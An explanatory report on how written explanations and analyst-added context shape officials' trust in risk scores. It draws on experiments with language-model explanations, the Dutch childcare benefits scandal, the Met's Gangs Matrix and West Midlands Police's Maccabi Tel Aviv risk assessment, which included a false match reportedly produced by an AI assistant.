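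Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no reasoning. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference small enough to be chance. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so the models contained information about which answers were doubtful that readers didn't get from their ordinary explanations.

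Most of these participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to risk scoring. The 320 participants saw a table of facts about a person, along with a language model's prediction of whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. One group got the prediction without an explanation. The others also read a narrative reason for it, which the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After every decision they learned whether they had been right.

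People who read the neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw only the prediction, but they weren't more accurate. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. In a hypothetical case, a model is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow its right predictions 3 percentage points more often and its wrong ones 7 points more often. For every 100 decisions, they gain 2.1 correct ones from the right predictions and lose 2.1 from the wrong ones, so their accuracy doesn't change.

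Reliance fell back somewhat when the texts were written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, and decisions took longer. A stated cause may therefore influence an official even when it looks quite ordinary.

How much an explanation misleads seems to depend on its format and on the reader's experience with AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. People with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between the two. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. With bar charts, however, the experienced group switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

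Some experiments have found that explanations had no effect on people's confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.7 or 5.8 out of 7 whether they read an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty or no explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which studied fact-checking with an AI's help, used the same three conditions and may describe the same experiment. In it, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more and the underlying evidence slightly less. These correlations can't show which came first, but one participant's comment suggests that distrust led to checking: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

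Evidence can also make people too confident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people checking claims were more confident with retrieved passages than with an AI's explanation, whether they were right or wrong. With either aid, their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the analyst's sentence with source documents would therefore not remove the problem, though it would give the official something to check.

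The models in these studies are older than those now in use. Marusich and colleagues regenerated the explanations with newer models and expected similar results, but they didn't test the new explanations on people. People who uncritically follow a more accurate model's explanations will make fewer mistakes, because fewer of its predictions are wrong, but greater accuracy doesn't make the remaining wrong predictions easier to recognise.

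### What a stated cause is good for

Officials still have reason to see more than the score, because a cause can tell them what to do, as in the case of the two brothers in the English force. A reviewer who sees only "30%" can't tell whether to start with the rent, the household or the income.

A stated cause also gives people something specific to dispute. The claimant can answer "undeclared removals work" by showing that the web page isn't hers, but she can't answer "30%". If the file lists two house moves as the reason for her high score and she has never moved, she can quickly show the mistake. This benefit depends on the file making clear whether the stated cause describes the model or the analyst's suspicion, because disproving the suspicion doesn't show that anything is wrong with the score.

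A story can even lead people to use a statistic that they would otherwise ignore. Dawes (1999) discusses judgements about which company's taxi was involved in an accident. People take account of a company's accident rate when it comes with a reason to suspect the particular taxi, such as badly trained drivers. The Douglas County caseworkers, who never used the percentages on their screens, might have given them some weight if each had come with a sentence explaining why such families tend to have trouble. That would be an improvement only if they gave the percentages the right weight.

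Wording that reflects real uncertainty also helps. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. An official who can order a review, however, can act on the doubt.

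Explaining an outcome biases people's estimates less when they also think about other outcomes. Hirt and Markman found that participants who explained two possible outcomes made less biased estimates than those who explained one, even when the second outcome wasn't the opposite of the first, but the alternative had to be plausible. An analyst who writes down why the claim might be sound is doing the same thing, as long as she can think of a reason she takes seriously.

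### From experiments to working officials

Most participants in these experiments were students or people paid a few dollars online. They had no training in the subject, and their mistakes had no consequences. The effects could be smaller among professionals for two reasons. Professionals know more, and Tešić and Hahn's participants often relied on what they already knew when they had heard of the topic. Officials also tend to regard analysts as experts, and an explanation raised confidence in an expert's claim by about half as many points as in a layperson's. Readers still believed the expert's claims more, because their confidence in them was higher to begin with.

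Expertise doesn't remove the effects altogether. Tversky and Kahneman found the conjunction effect among doctors and professional forecasters, Slovic's handicappers knew their subject, and Oskamp's judges included practising psychologists. Feedback doesn't necessarily help either. Officials rarely get it quickly, if at all, but Marusich and colleagues' participants got it after every decision and were no more accurate with explanations than without them.

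Professionals who have already made up their minds may also resist an explanation more than the laypeople in the experiments, who had usually never thought about the claim before. The Douglas County caseworkers, for example, resisted scores that contradicted their view. A stated cause is therefore likely to have the most influence on an official who reads it first and has only a few minutes for the file, like the bail judges who decided from a report before the hearing. None of these experiments gave working officials real cases with and without a stated cause and then followed the outcomes, so they do not show how many decisions a stated cause changes or how many of those changes are mistakes.

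## How does confirmation bias shape the search for context?

An analyst has usually seen the score before she starts looking for a cause. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read or weigh information so that it supports what one already believes. Even an honest, careful analyst who copies every record correctly can produce a misleading file, because of which records she chose to open and when she stopped looking.

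### From a score to a story

Claim 4471 illustrates how this might happen. The analyst opens the file and sees a flag and a 30% score. The claim is still probably sound, but she now asks what kind of overpayment it contains instead of whether it contains one. She checks the vehicle register and a search engine, where signs of undeclared work would appear, but doesn't ask for the rent statement, which might show that the claim is in order. Then she finds the removals page and assumes that it belongs to the claimant. Without the flag, she might have dismissed the match because the name is so common. She now has an explanation that fits the score, so she writes her line and opens the next file without phoning the firm, though a call would have shown that somebody else runs it.

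Researchers have documented only parts of this sequence among people who add context to risk scores. The Dutch police analysts started from CAS predictions and searched for reasons, but the published account mostly covers what they added, not which records they did not open.

Confirmation bias was clearest at that station later, when the analysts used CAS as a second opinion and gave it weight only if it agreed with them. Like the caseworkers in Douglas County, they were protecting their own view rather than the score. An analyst with 400 unfamiliar claims has no view to protect, so she may well start from the score, but this is an inference, and no one observed it in either place.

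The evidence for one-sided searching comes mainly from criminal investigations. *Justice at Risk* (De Beuf, van Es and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which police who had a suspect tended to look only for more incriminating evidence and ignore contrary evidence. An inspection of West Midlands Police also found confirmation bias, as the next section describes. The idea that analysts stop searching once they have a plausible cause has the least direct support, although a long queue of files gives them a good reason to do so.

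### Ten lookups

A search can produce a suspicious-looking file even if the analyst reads every item correctly. Suppose she checks ten sources about a claimant, and each has a 10% chance of showing something that looks bad but has no connection with overpayments, such as a new van or a second telephone number. If the sources are independent, then

P(at least one hit) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Seven lookups are enough to make a hit more likely than not, and with twenty the probability is 88%. Real sources often overlap, since the same van can appear in the register and on a web page. Overlap makes the analyst somewhat less likely to find anything, but when she does, she is more likely to find several items that seem to support each other.

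If she does ten such lookups for each of the 400 flagged claims, she will find something for about 260 of them. About 78 of those claims contain an overpayment and 182 are sound, so the risk of overpayment in a claim where she finds something is still 30%.

Lookups that do contain some information can also mislead, though less obviously. Suppose an analyst runs ten lookups and one gets a hit. Each lookup turns up something for 15% of overpaid claims and 10% of sound ones, so a hit has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An official who reads only about the hit would raise his estimate of the risk from 30% to 39%. But each lookup that finds nothing has a ratio of 0.94, and nine of them together outweigh the hit. An official who knew about all ten would put the risk at 28%, slightly lower than before the search. The analyst can cause this error without concealing anything, by filling in a form that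 has a box for findings but none for sources that showed nothing.

### Nobody searches the other 9,600 claims

The analysts could report that about two-thirds of flagged claims show suspicious signs, which would seem to support the model. But if the lookups are meaningless, the analysts would find such signs for the same share of the 9,600 unflagged claims, or about 6,250. Nobody runs those searches, so the office has no comparison for its figure. The analysts also never see the 180 overpayments among the unflagged claims. They see only the overpayments that the model flagged, which can make the model look better than it is.

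Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the Dutch tax authorities adopted in 2013 to sort childcare benefit applications. The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores, and civil servants reviewed those with the highest. Reviewers could label an application as fraudulent but were not told why its score was high, so they knew that something might be wrong but not where to look or what would settle the matter.

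Reviewers who look for any error will often find one. The authorities treated parents as fraudsters over a missing signature or a late or incomplete payment of their own contribution, and falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Some of the automatically approved applications presumably contained the same errors. Parents who asked what was wrong or what evidence was missing often got no answer, so they could hardly supply the facts that would have cleared them.

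Institutional pressures may have contributed to this along with the reviewers' psychology. To show that their fraud detection worked, the authorities had to recover enough money to cover its costs, which Amnesty International calls a perverse incentive. The rules on repayment were also harsh. The report doesn't follow reviewers through individual cases, so it can't separate the effects of confirmation bias from those of these pressures. An unbiased reviewer who worked under the same rules and looked only at high scores would also have found many small errors and no reason to doubt the model.

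The authorities also searched by nationality, outside the risk model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, more than 97% of whom were not part of the alert. If 10% of applications from any group contain a small mistake, investigators would find about 600 such applications and could easily take them as proof of the suspicion. To learn whether 600 is unusual, the authorities would have had to search a similar number of other applicants just as thoroughly.

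One-sided searches can also affect later scores. The tax authorities developed their model by comparing past applications they had classed as correct or incorrect, and the model continued to learn from experience. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, 10% of which contain mistakes, and officials review 400 from the first group and 100 from the second. They find 40 incorrect applications in the first group and 10 in the second. If they then record all the unreviewed applications as correct, the first group appears to have four times the error rate, and a model trained on those records would send even more of its applications for review.

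The Dutch city of Rotterdam used risk scores to select welfare recipients for investigation. Small errors there also led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands for flagged people, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. In May 2026, a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026).

### How context changes the reading of evidence

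The best evidence that people read ambiguous items as support for what they already believe comes from forensic science. In an early experiment by Itiel Dror and a colleague, fingerprint examiners judged pairs of prints from their own earlier casework again, this time with information suggesting that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. In another study, DNA analysts came to different opinions about the same mixed sample if they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain.

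The early fingerprint experiments involved only a handful of examiners, and not all of the 17% can be attributed to misleading context. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners sometimes change their minds without it. If they would have changed 10% of their judgements anyway, the context would account for only 7 of the 17 points. But the case for an effect no longer depends on these small studies. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko that found an influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Whether the bias appears depends partly on how ambiguous the evidence is, and a web page with a common name on it is ambiguous.

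Some forensic scientists reply that context makes their decisions more accurate. This can be true, because most people who confess are probably guilty, so a confession is a reason to expect the prints to match. But if the court also weighs the confession, context can make the examiner's evidence less useful. In an invented example, an examiner declares a match for 80% of pairs from the same finger and 1% of pairs from different fingers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. When she knows about a confession, she accepts less similar prints, and the rates rise to 90% and 6%. She may now be right more often, but the ratio has dropped to 15. A court that hears about both the confession and the match counts the confession twice and gets much weaker evidence from her than it thinks.

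*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* analyses this with a statistical model fitted to data on real examiners' accuracy. A commentary on it, *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, reports that lower thresholds can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The benefits office has the same problem if the analyst accepts the removals page as the claimant's because the score is high. The official then treats the score and the page as two separate reasons for suspicion, although the analyst's decision to accept the page depended partly on the score.

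Context can change what other people report. In experiments cited in *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, eyewitnesses who learned that a suspect had confessed often changed their line-up choice to match the confession, and people who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support. An analyst who phones a neighbourhood officer and begins by mentioning a high risk score might affect the officer's answer in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this with risk scores.

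De Beuf and colleagues tested whether a risk assessment changes how people read evidence, and mostly found that it did not. In three experiments, 604 Belgian and Dutch students and 75 Belgians eligible for jury service read a case file about an assault. The evidence was deliberately inconclusive, and the defendant denied the attack. Some files included an assessment that he was at low risk of reoffending, some included one that he was at high risk, and some had no assessment. The assessment had no measurable effect on verdicts or on ratings of the evidence. However, participants found the defendant's claim of innocence more credible when he was rated low risk than when he was rated high risk or not assessed.

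This result is a reason for caution in applying the forensic findings to analysts, but it doesn't rule out the effect. Few participants were professionals, and the files were short. The question was about a past crime, for which the risk of reoffending isn't supposed to matter, whereas an analyst reads her material to explain the score. The participants also received a finished file and didn't have to search for anything. The ten lookups, by contrast, can mislead an official even if everyone reads each item correctly.

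### How it differs from automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Confirmation bias can favor any existing belief, including one that has nothing to do with a machine. If an official thinks a claim is sound but its risk score is high, automation bias would lead him to accept the score, while confirmation bias would lead him to look for reasons to reject it. When the score matches what he already thinks, both biases lead to the same decision, so an observer can't tell which one is influencing him.

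In his thesis, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms*, Selten (2021) points out that some confirmation bias protects people from automation bias, because they compare the machine's advice with what they believe. But it offers no protection when the advice is wrong in a way they already find plausible.

Automation bias and confirmation bias can occur in the same case. Suppose the benefits model flags a claim because its data contain two address changes. The analyst sees a tenancy record with the same address all year but, because of automation bias, assumes that the model has more recent information. She then looks for a reason why the claimant keeps moving and finds a forum post in which someone with the same name asks about short-term rooms. Because of confirmation bias, she takes the post as evidence of the moves. Her first mistake is now harder to catch,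 because the file contains a document that seems to support two moves that never happened.

Automation bias and confirmation bias can also affect different people. At the Dutch station, the managers' faith in CAS was close to automation bias, while the analysts were more prone to confirmation bias.

### An experiment with 124 police officers

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested which of the two biases is stronger among Dutch police officers. About 400 officers in four local departments received an online survey in 2021, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), which gave 294 responses. In each scenario, the officer had to help close off the area by choosing between two locations on a map. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended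 one of the locations.

The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location would fit their professional judgement. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape by motorway in a fast car, so a location near the motorway fits. The system randomly recommended either the fitting location or the other one. In about half the cases it also gave a reason, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

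| Recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted a recommendation about 0.38 points more when it matched their own judgement, a statistically significant difference, but explaining the recommendation had no significant effect on trust. An explanation may have helped slightly when the recommendation went against their judgement, but the experiment was too small to be sure. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that explanations will rarely change their minds.

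The paper's wording is stronger than these numbers support. It says that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought", but even recommendations that contradicted their judgement scored well above 4, the scale's midpoint. Trust was also only loosely related to behaviour. Each extra point of trust raised the odds that an officer followed the recommendation by about 28%, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 60%.

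Trusting advice more when it fits one's own knowledge can be reasonable. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the better of two locations 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time, and when they disagree, each is right only half the time. An officer who knows this should trust the system much more when it agrees with them. To show a bias, the experiment would have needed a correct location and a measure of how much weight the officers should have given the system.

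The researchers registered their plan in advance but changed some of it. They switched to a statistical method that accounts for several answers coming from the same officer, and the simpler methods gave the same results. They also left out of the analysis a group that had received no recommendation, although it could have helped show how far the system moved officers from what they would have chosen alone. Officers whose unexplained advice fitted their judgement also reported somewhat more trust in technology generally than those whose unexplained advice did not fit, either by chance or because of the recommendations themselves.

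Like the causes that analysts write, each reason in this experiment was one plausible sentence about how criminals behave. Such sentences made laypeople more confident in claims they knew little about, as the previous section described. The officers already had a view about escape routes, which may be why the sentences had so little effect on them. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), an experiment on predictive policing with retired officers and laypeople, had a partly different result. Combining text and visual explanations raised the retired officers' trust in the system but didn't improve their decisions. No type of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree.

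The experiment tested how these officers responded to a recommendation. None of them searched for information, so the results are better evidence about the decision-maker who reads the analyst's file than about the analyst who compiles it.

### Following the score for some people and not others

People may also follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype, a tendency called selective adherence. Selten and colleagues build on experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. The result does not show whether participants trusted both kinds of advice too much.

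In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

Selective adherence can produce unequal treatment even if the algorithm's errors are evenly distributed. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers check every flag. If they reject 60 of the wrong flags in one group and 30 in the other, 40 people in the first group and 70 in the second face undeserved consequences, a disparity that an audit of the model alone would miss.

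Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. Working officials may also be less prone to selective adherence than the earlier participants were. We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single experiment run at that time.

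## What happens when nobody checks the added information?

The removals page in the file on claim 4471 belongs to someone else, and one phone call would have shown it. So far the mistake affects one claim in one office, but it can spread if the office shares its files. Suppose the analyst notes "web page in the same name offers removals". A colleague summarises this as "appears to run a removals business". The benefits official then tells the council's housing department that the claimant has an undeclared business, and a housing officer enters "benefit fraud" on the tenancy record. Nobody in this chain has lied or learned anything new, but the final record leaves out the original doubt and the web address a reader would need to check the claim.

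An item's provenance is the record of where it came from, who added it and how sure they were. Without it, a reader can't check the item at its source or tell whether two mentions of it are independent. The tenancy record and the benefits file would appear to show that two organisations had the same concern, though both depend on one web page.

Mistakes are also hard to correct once the record of where information came from is lost. If the office sends an item to five organisations and each passes it to two more, there are 15 copies outside the office. Even if each holder has a 90% chance of receiving a correction and acting on it, the chance that all 15 do so is about 21%.

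### The Gangs Matrix

After police shot Mark Duggan in London in 2011 and riots spread across England, the government blamed gangs and declared war on them. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*, no later review confirmed that gangs had been responsible. But by early 2012, London's police had a new database of supposed gang members, the Gangs Matrix.

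The Metropolitan Police (the Met) says that it scored each person on evidence of violence and weapons offences, and on intelligence that they had access to weapons, were involved in gang violence or were at risk from it. Intelligence is information that the police hold but may not have proved, such as a report of who somebody spends time with. The score put each person into a red, amber or green group. The *Gangs Matrix Review* (2018), by the London mayor's office for policing (MOPAC), adds that drug offences didn't count and that the Matrix also scored people as victims of violence.

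The most important judgement came before the score, when officers in each borough decided who was a gang member and so who went on the list. Central units could recommend names, but the borough had the final say. To meet the threshold, a person had to be identified as a gang member, and reliable intelligence from more than one source had to support this. The Met defined a gang partly by whether its members and other people saw it as a distinct group.

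A person could therefore be listed with almost no score. Amnesty International found that 40% of those listed had a harm score of zero, which Computer Weekly says meant the police had no record of them being involved in a violent offence. If the score worked as the Met describes, the police should have had no scored intelligence about weapons for these people either. Some may have been listed as possible victims. For the others, the police had little more than an officer's belief that they belonged to a gang.

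The Met's operating model also required people to reach a minimum score before they went on the list. Boroughs weren't following the model unless the minimum was zero or a score as a victim was enough. When Computer Weekly asked how the scores were calculated and how intelligence affected them, the Met declined to give further details.

Jamie Grace, a law lecturer, pointed out to Computer Weekly that the software treated a record of possible gang activity as a concrete piece of data. He was unsure how the ranking could reflect how certain that intelligence was. For example, one officer might think that a boy may have been with gang members, while another has heard him boast of membership. If both officers tick the same box, the software receives the same input despite the very different evidence behind it.

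### Two sources that are really one

The rule that more than one source must support an entry works only if the sources learned about the person separately, and the items that reached the Matrix often came from the same social life. Oliver Feeley-Sprague of Amnesty International told Computer Weekly that names entered police reports for all sorts of reasons, such as being in a car that officers stopped. Police also used social media and people's networks of association as corroborating intelligence.

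Suppose police correctly list ten gang members, each of whom has five different friends outside the gang. Officers can see all 50 friendships on social media. Over the year, they stop cars carrying the gang members and write down the names of ten of these friends, who are riding with them. On a loose reading of the rule, those ten now have two sources against them, a police report and an online connection. But both sources reflect the same friendship, because the ten were in the cars as friends of the gang members. If officers add them, half of the 20 people on the list are not in a gang.

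Partner organisations could add to the problem, because the Met both accepted intelligence from them and sent them the Matrix. If a youth worker read in the Matrix that a boy was in a gang and later mentioned it to an officer, the remark would seem to confirm what the police had told the youth worker in the first place. Neither the regulator's findings nor the press reports describe such a case, but an officer who didn't know where the youth worker had heard it couldn't tell that the information had come from the police.

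Victims were at particular risk of being misclassified. About 75% of the people on the Matrix had been victims of violence, according to Amnesty International. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that the Met's use of the database didn't properly distinguish victims from offenders (*Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*). The campaign group StopWatch says that police wrongly presumed that victims of gang-related crime were associated with gangs. If a gang stabs someone, a search of police records will find the victim and the gang in the same report, but an analyst has to read the report to learn how they are connected.

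Everyone who could have checked an entry had a reason to leave it to someone else. The borough's officers had local knowledge, but they had added the name themselves. Central staff could have compared boroughs, but the ICO found no effective central governance, oversight or audit over several years, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with gangs matrix enforcement notice*. MOPAC first reviewed the Matrix in 2018, six years after the Matrix began, and no one had reviewed it before then.

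The listed people knew best whether they were in a gang. But there was apparently no formal process for telling them they were listed, and they had no way to challenge their entry. Computer Weekly reports that many found out by chance, such as when an employer turned them away at a job interview or the council threatened to evict them. The article doesn't give a number.

### When the list leaves the police

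The Met shared the Matrix with the border agency, prosecutors, housing associations, local authorities, schools and job centres. The ICO found that it often did so without any agreement on how the recipient could use the information. Practice varied by borough, and Feeley-Sprague described one that emailed its list to everyone coming to a meeting and another that only projected it on a screen because officers considered it sensitive.

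An entry can seem more certain to the people who receive it than to the officer who wrote it. To the police, green meant the lowest risk on the list, and 64% of the people listed were green. A housing officer who has never seen the full list may not be reassured by a green rating, and may notice only that the police list a tenant as a gang member. She can't see whether the entry is based on a conviction or on police stopping a car, and she has good reason to assume that the police checked it.

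The job centre and the school can make the same assumption. If all of them become warier of a young man, he may lose a home, a job and a school place because of one officer's judgement. Each organisation may think its response is mild, and none of them has to consider their combined effect.

StopWatch says that when the police removed people from the list, they kept their details on an informal list of gang associates. Anyone who later searched that informal list would have seen the suspicion but might not have learned that the police had withdrawn it. The files were also unencrypted and easy to lose, and poor control over the data led to a serious breach at Newham Council, which the ICO fined £145,000.

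Computer Weekly reports that 78% of the people on the Matrix were Black. MOPAC found that young Black men of African-Caribbean background made up a larger share of the people on the Matrix than of victims or perpetrators of serious violence. The data were too limited for MOPAC to prove or disprove that discrimination was the reason. MOPAC also counted 859 listed people in the most vulnerable tenth of London's wards and 81 in the least vulnerable tenth. More violence in the most vulnerable wards would produce such a difference, and so would more police stops, because officers use reports from those stops to list people.

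### Did being on the list reduce violence?

The Met argued that the Matrix saved lives, relying on a MOPAC analysis of 7,000 people who had been on the list. The share of them receiving convictions, cautions or warnings grew before police added them, fell sharply once they were on the list, and fell more gradually after they came off it. The number who became victims followed a similar pattern. MOPAC concluded that the Matrix reduced offending and victimisation, and recommended that the Met keep it, with changes.

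Much of this fall could have happened without the Matrix. Suppose 10,000 young people each have a 5% chance of being convicted of violence in any year. About 500 are convicted this year, and the police put them on a list. Next year about 25 of them will be convicted, a fall of 95%, even if the police do nothing with the list. Real people differ in how likely they are to offend, so the automatic fall would be smaller, but police who list people soon after an offence will always see some of it. The same applies to victims, since few people are stabbed two years in a row.

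Age and prison also reduce offending over the years. To separate these effects from those of the Matrix, MOPAC would have needed to compare the people listed with similar young people who were never listed. It acknowledged that limits on the data from partner organisations prevented it from identifying the specific reasons for the improvement.

Even a real effect would be weak evidence that the entries were right. Police attention or a mentor may well have helped some of the red group. But a person with no violent offences on record had no such offending to reduce, so a wrong entry could harm them and was unlikely to help.

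### Fixing the procedures and keeping the names

In November 2018, the ICO gave the Met six months to comply with data protection law. According to MOPAC (2021), the ICO's notice required better storage, security and sharing of data. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Met removed 374 people, and MOPAC records that the ICO confirmed the Met's compliance in February 2020.

Then the musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK took the Met to court. In November 2022, the Met admitted that it had operated the database unlawfully and agreed to remove most of the people on it, according to *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) by Liberty, the human rights organisation that represented the claimants. Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reports that the Met later removed nearly two-thirds of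 the names.

So the Met had satisfied its regulator less than three years before it conceded that the database was unlawful. Both could happen because a police force can encrypt a list and sign an agreement with every recipient even if many of the names shouldn't be on it. The removals don't prove that every deleted entry was false when an officer made it, since some people may have left a gang in the meantime. But it took a lawsuit to make the Met delete most of those entries.

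The Met stopped using the Matrix on 13 February 2024 but kept the data for another year so that people could ask what it had held on them. According to *Gangs*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Jones, 2025), the Met deleted the data on 13 February 2025. The deletion prevents the police from using the data further, which protects the people on the list. However, a man who suspects that he lost a flat because of an old entry can no longer get that entry from the Met, and the deletion doesn't by itself remove any copy that a borough emailed to a housing association.

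The Met now uses a Violence Harm Assessment to identify violent people. Ffrench and Whitfield, who campaign against such tools, acknowledge that it is more systematic than the Matrix. It scores people on various offences for a limited time, and the police don't share it with partner organisations. This removes two of the ways the Matrix did harm. But Ffrench and Whitfield still consider the assessment discriminatory, and report that 67% of the people on it are Black, which the Met has not been able to explain.

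### A risk assessment for a football match

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police wrote the risk assessment for the match in words, without a computed score. This report includes the case because inspectors reconstructed what happened to the added information in unusual detail. They collected about 200 documents, interviewed 20 people and watched recordings of the meetings.

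Their preliminary findings are in a letter from Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, to the home secretary. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) warns that his views may change as new information arrives. He also says that he inspects how well forces work, not whether individual officers committed misconduct.

In practice, the decision-maker was Birmingham's safety advisory group, which the city council runs to advise on large events. British police put a gold commander in charge of strategy for such an event, a silver commander in charge of the plan, and bronze commanders in charge of tasks such as intelligence. At first, the force wanted to accommodate the visiting fans. It changed its position after meeting online on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, and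 after reading official Dutch reports on the disorder there.

| October 2025 | What the police gave the advisory group | What the inspectors concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 October | Oral briefing by the silver commander | Not materially inaccurate, apart from a colleague's error about the number of burned flags |
| 10 October | Letter from the gold commander | Some false statements and an unbalanced account of Amsterdam |
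| 16 October | Oral briefing by other representatives | Did not repeat the letter's errors or its lack of balance |
| 24 October | Written report by the silver commander | Repeated the letter's errors and added others |

On 16 October, the group advised that Maccabi fans should get no tickets, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day. After strong public criticism, the chair asked the force for a written report on the information behind its assessment. The report was for another meeting on 24 October and contained considerably more material than the oral briefings. By the time the silver commander set out the evidence at length, the force had already recommended the ban and was under pressure to defend it.

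### Eight errors in one report

Cooke's letter lists eight errors in the report of 24 October.

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found |
| --- | --- |
| Maccabi last played in Britain in November 2023, against West Ham | This match never took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200 |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and wrongly presented the result as fact |
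| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag that someone had pulled down, and official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver, and there were attacks on other vehicles |
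| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal, apparently a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The figure of 5,000 officers may have come from a different match. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that when they mentioned 5,000 officers in their briefing, they meant the number they understood had been deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. The force's own records of the briefing put the number in Amsterdam at about 2,000. An officer who compared the report with those records would have seen that something was wrong without phoning anyone, though the records did not contain the figure of 1,200 that the Dutch gave later.

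The claim about the river exaggerated what happened and also reversed the roles, presenting Maccabi supporters as the attackers when a Maccabi supporter had been the victim. The Met's Matrix had similarly treated some victims of gangs as gang members. In both cases, a reader who knew only that a person or group had been involved in a violent incident could easily confuse the roles. The official Dutch reports, which the force had assessed, gave the correct version of the river incident.

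Every error except the one about the West Ham match makes the fans or the disorder look worse. If seven errors were each equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all seven going this way would be 1 in 128. This figure overstates the case, because the errors drew on the same few conversations and reports, and because Cooke lists only some of the errors. The pattern still supports his conclusion that confirmation bias influenced what the force told the group and how strongly. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

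### The match that never took place

Inspectors got two accounts of where the West Ham match came from. The chief constable told them that the force had used no AI tools to prepare the report, and he repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. Someone else from the force told the inspectors clearly that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Cooke's letter describes the second account as contradicting the first, but does not reproduce the search.

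If the second account is right, the force had so completely lost track of where the item came from that its most senior officer gave Parliament a wrong answer about it. The sentence in the report read just like a fact that an officer had looked up. A search of past fixtures would have exposed the error in minutes, but someone first had to suspect that a statement with an opponent, a competition and an exact date might be false.

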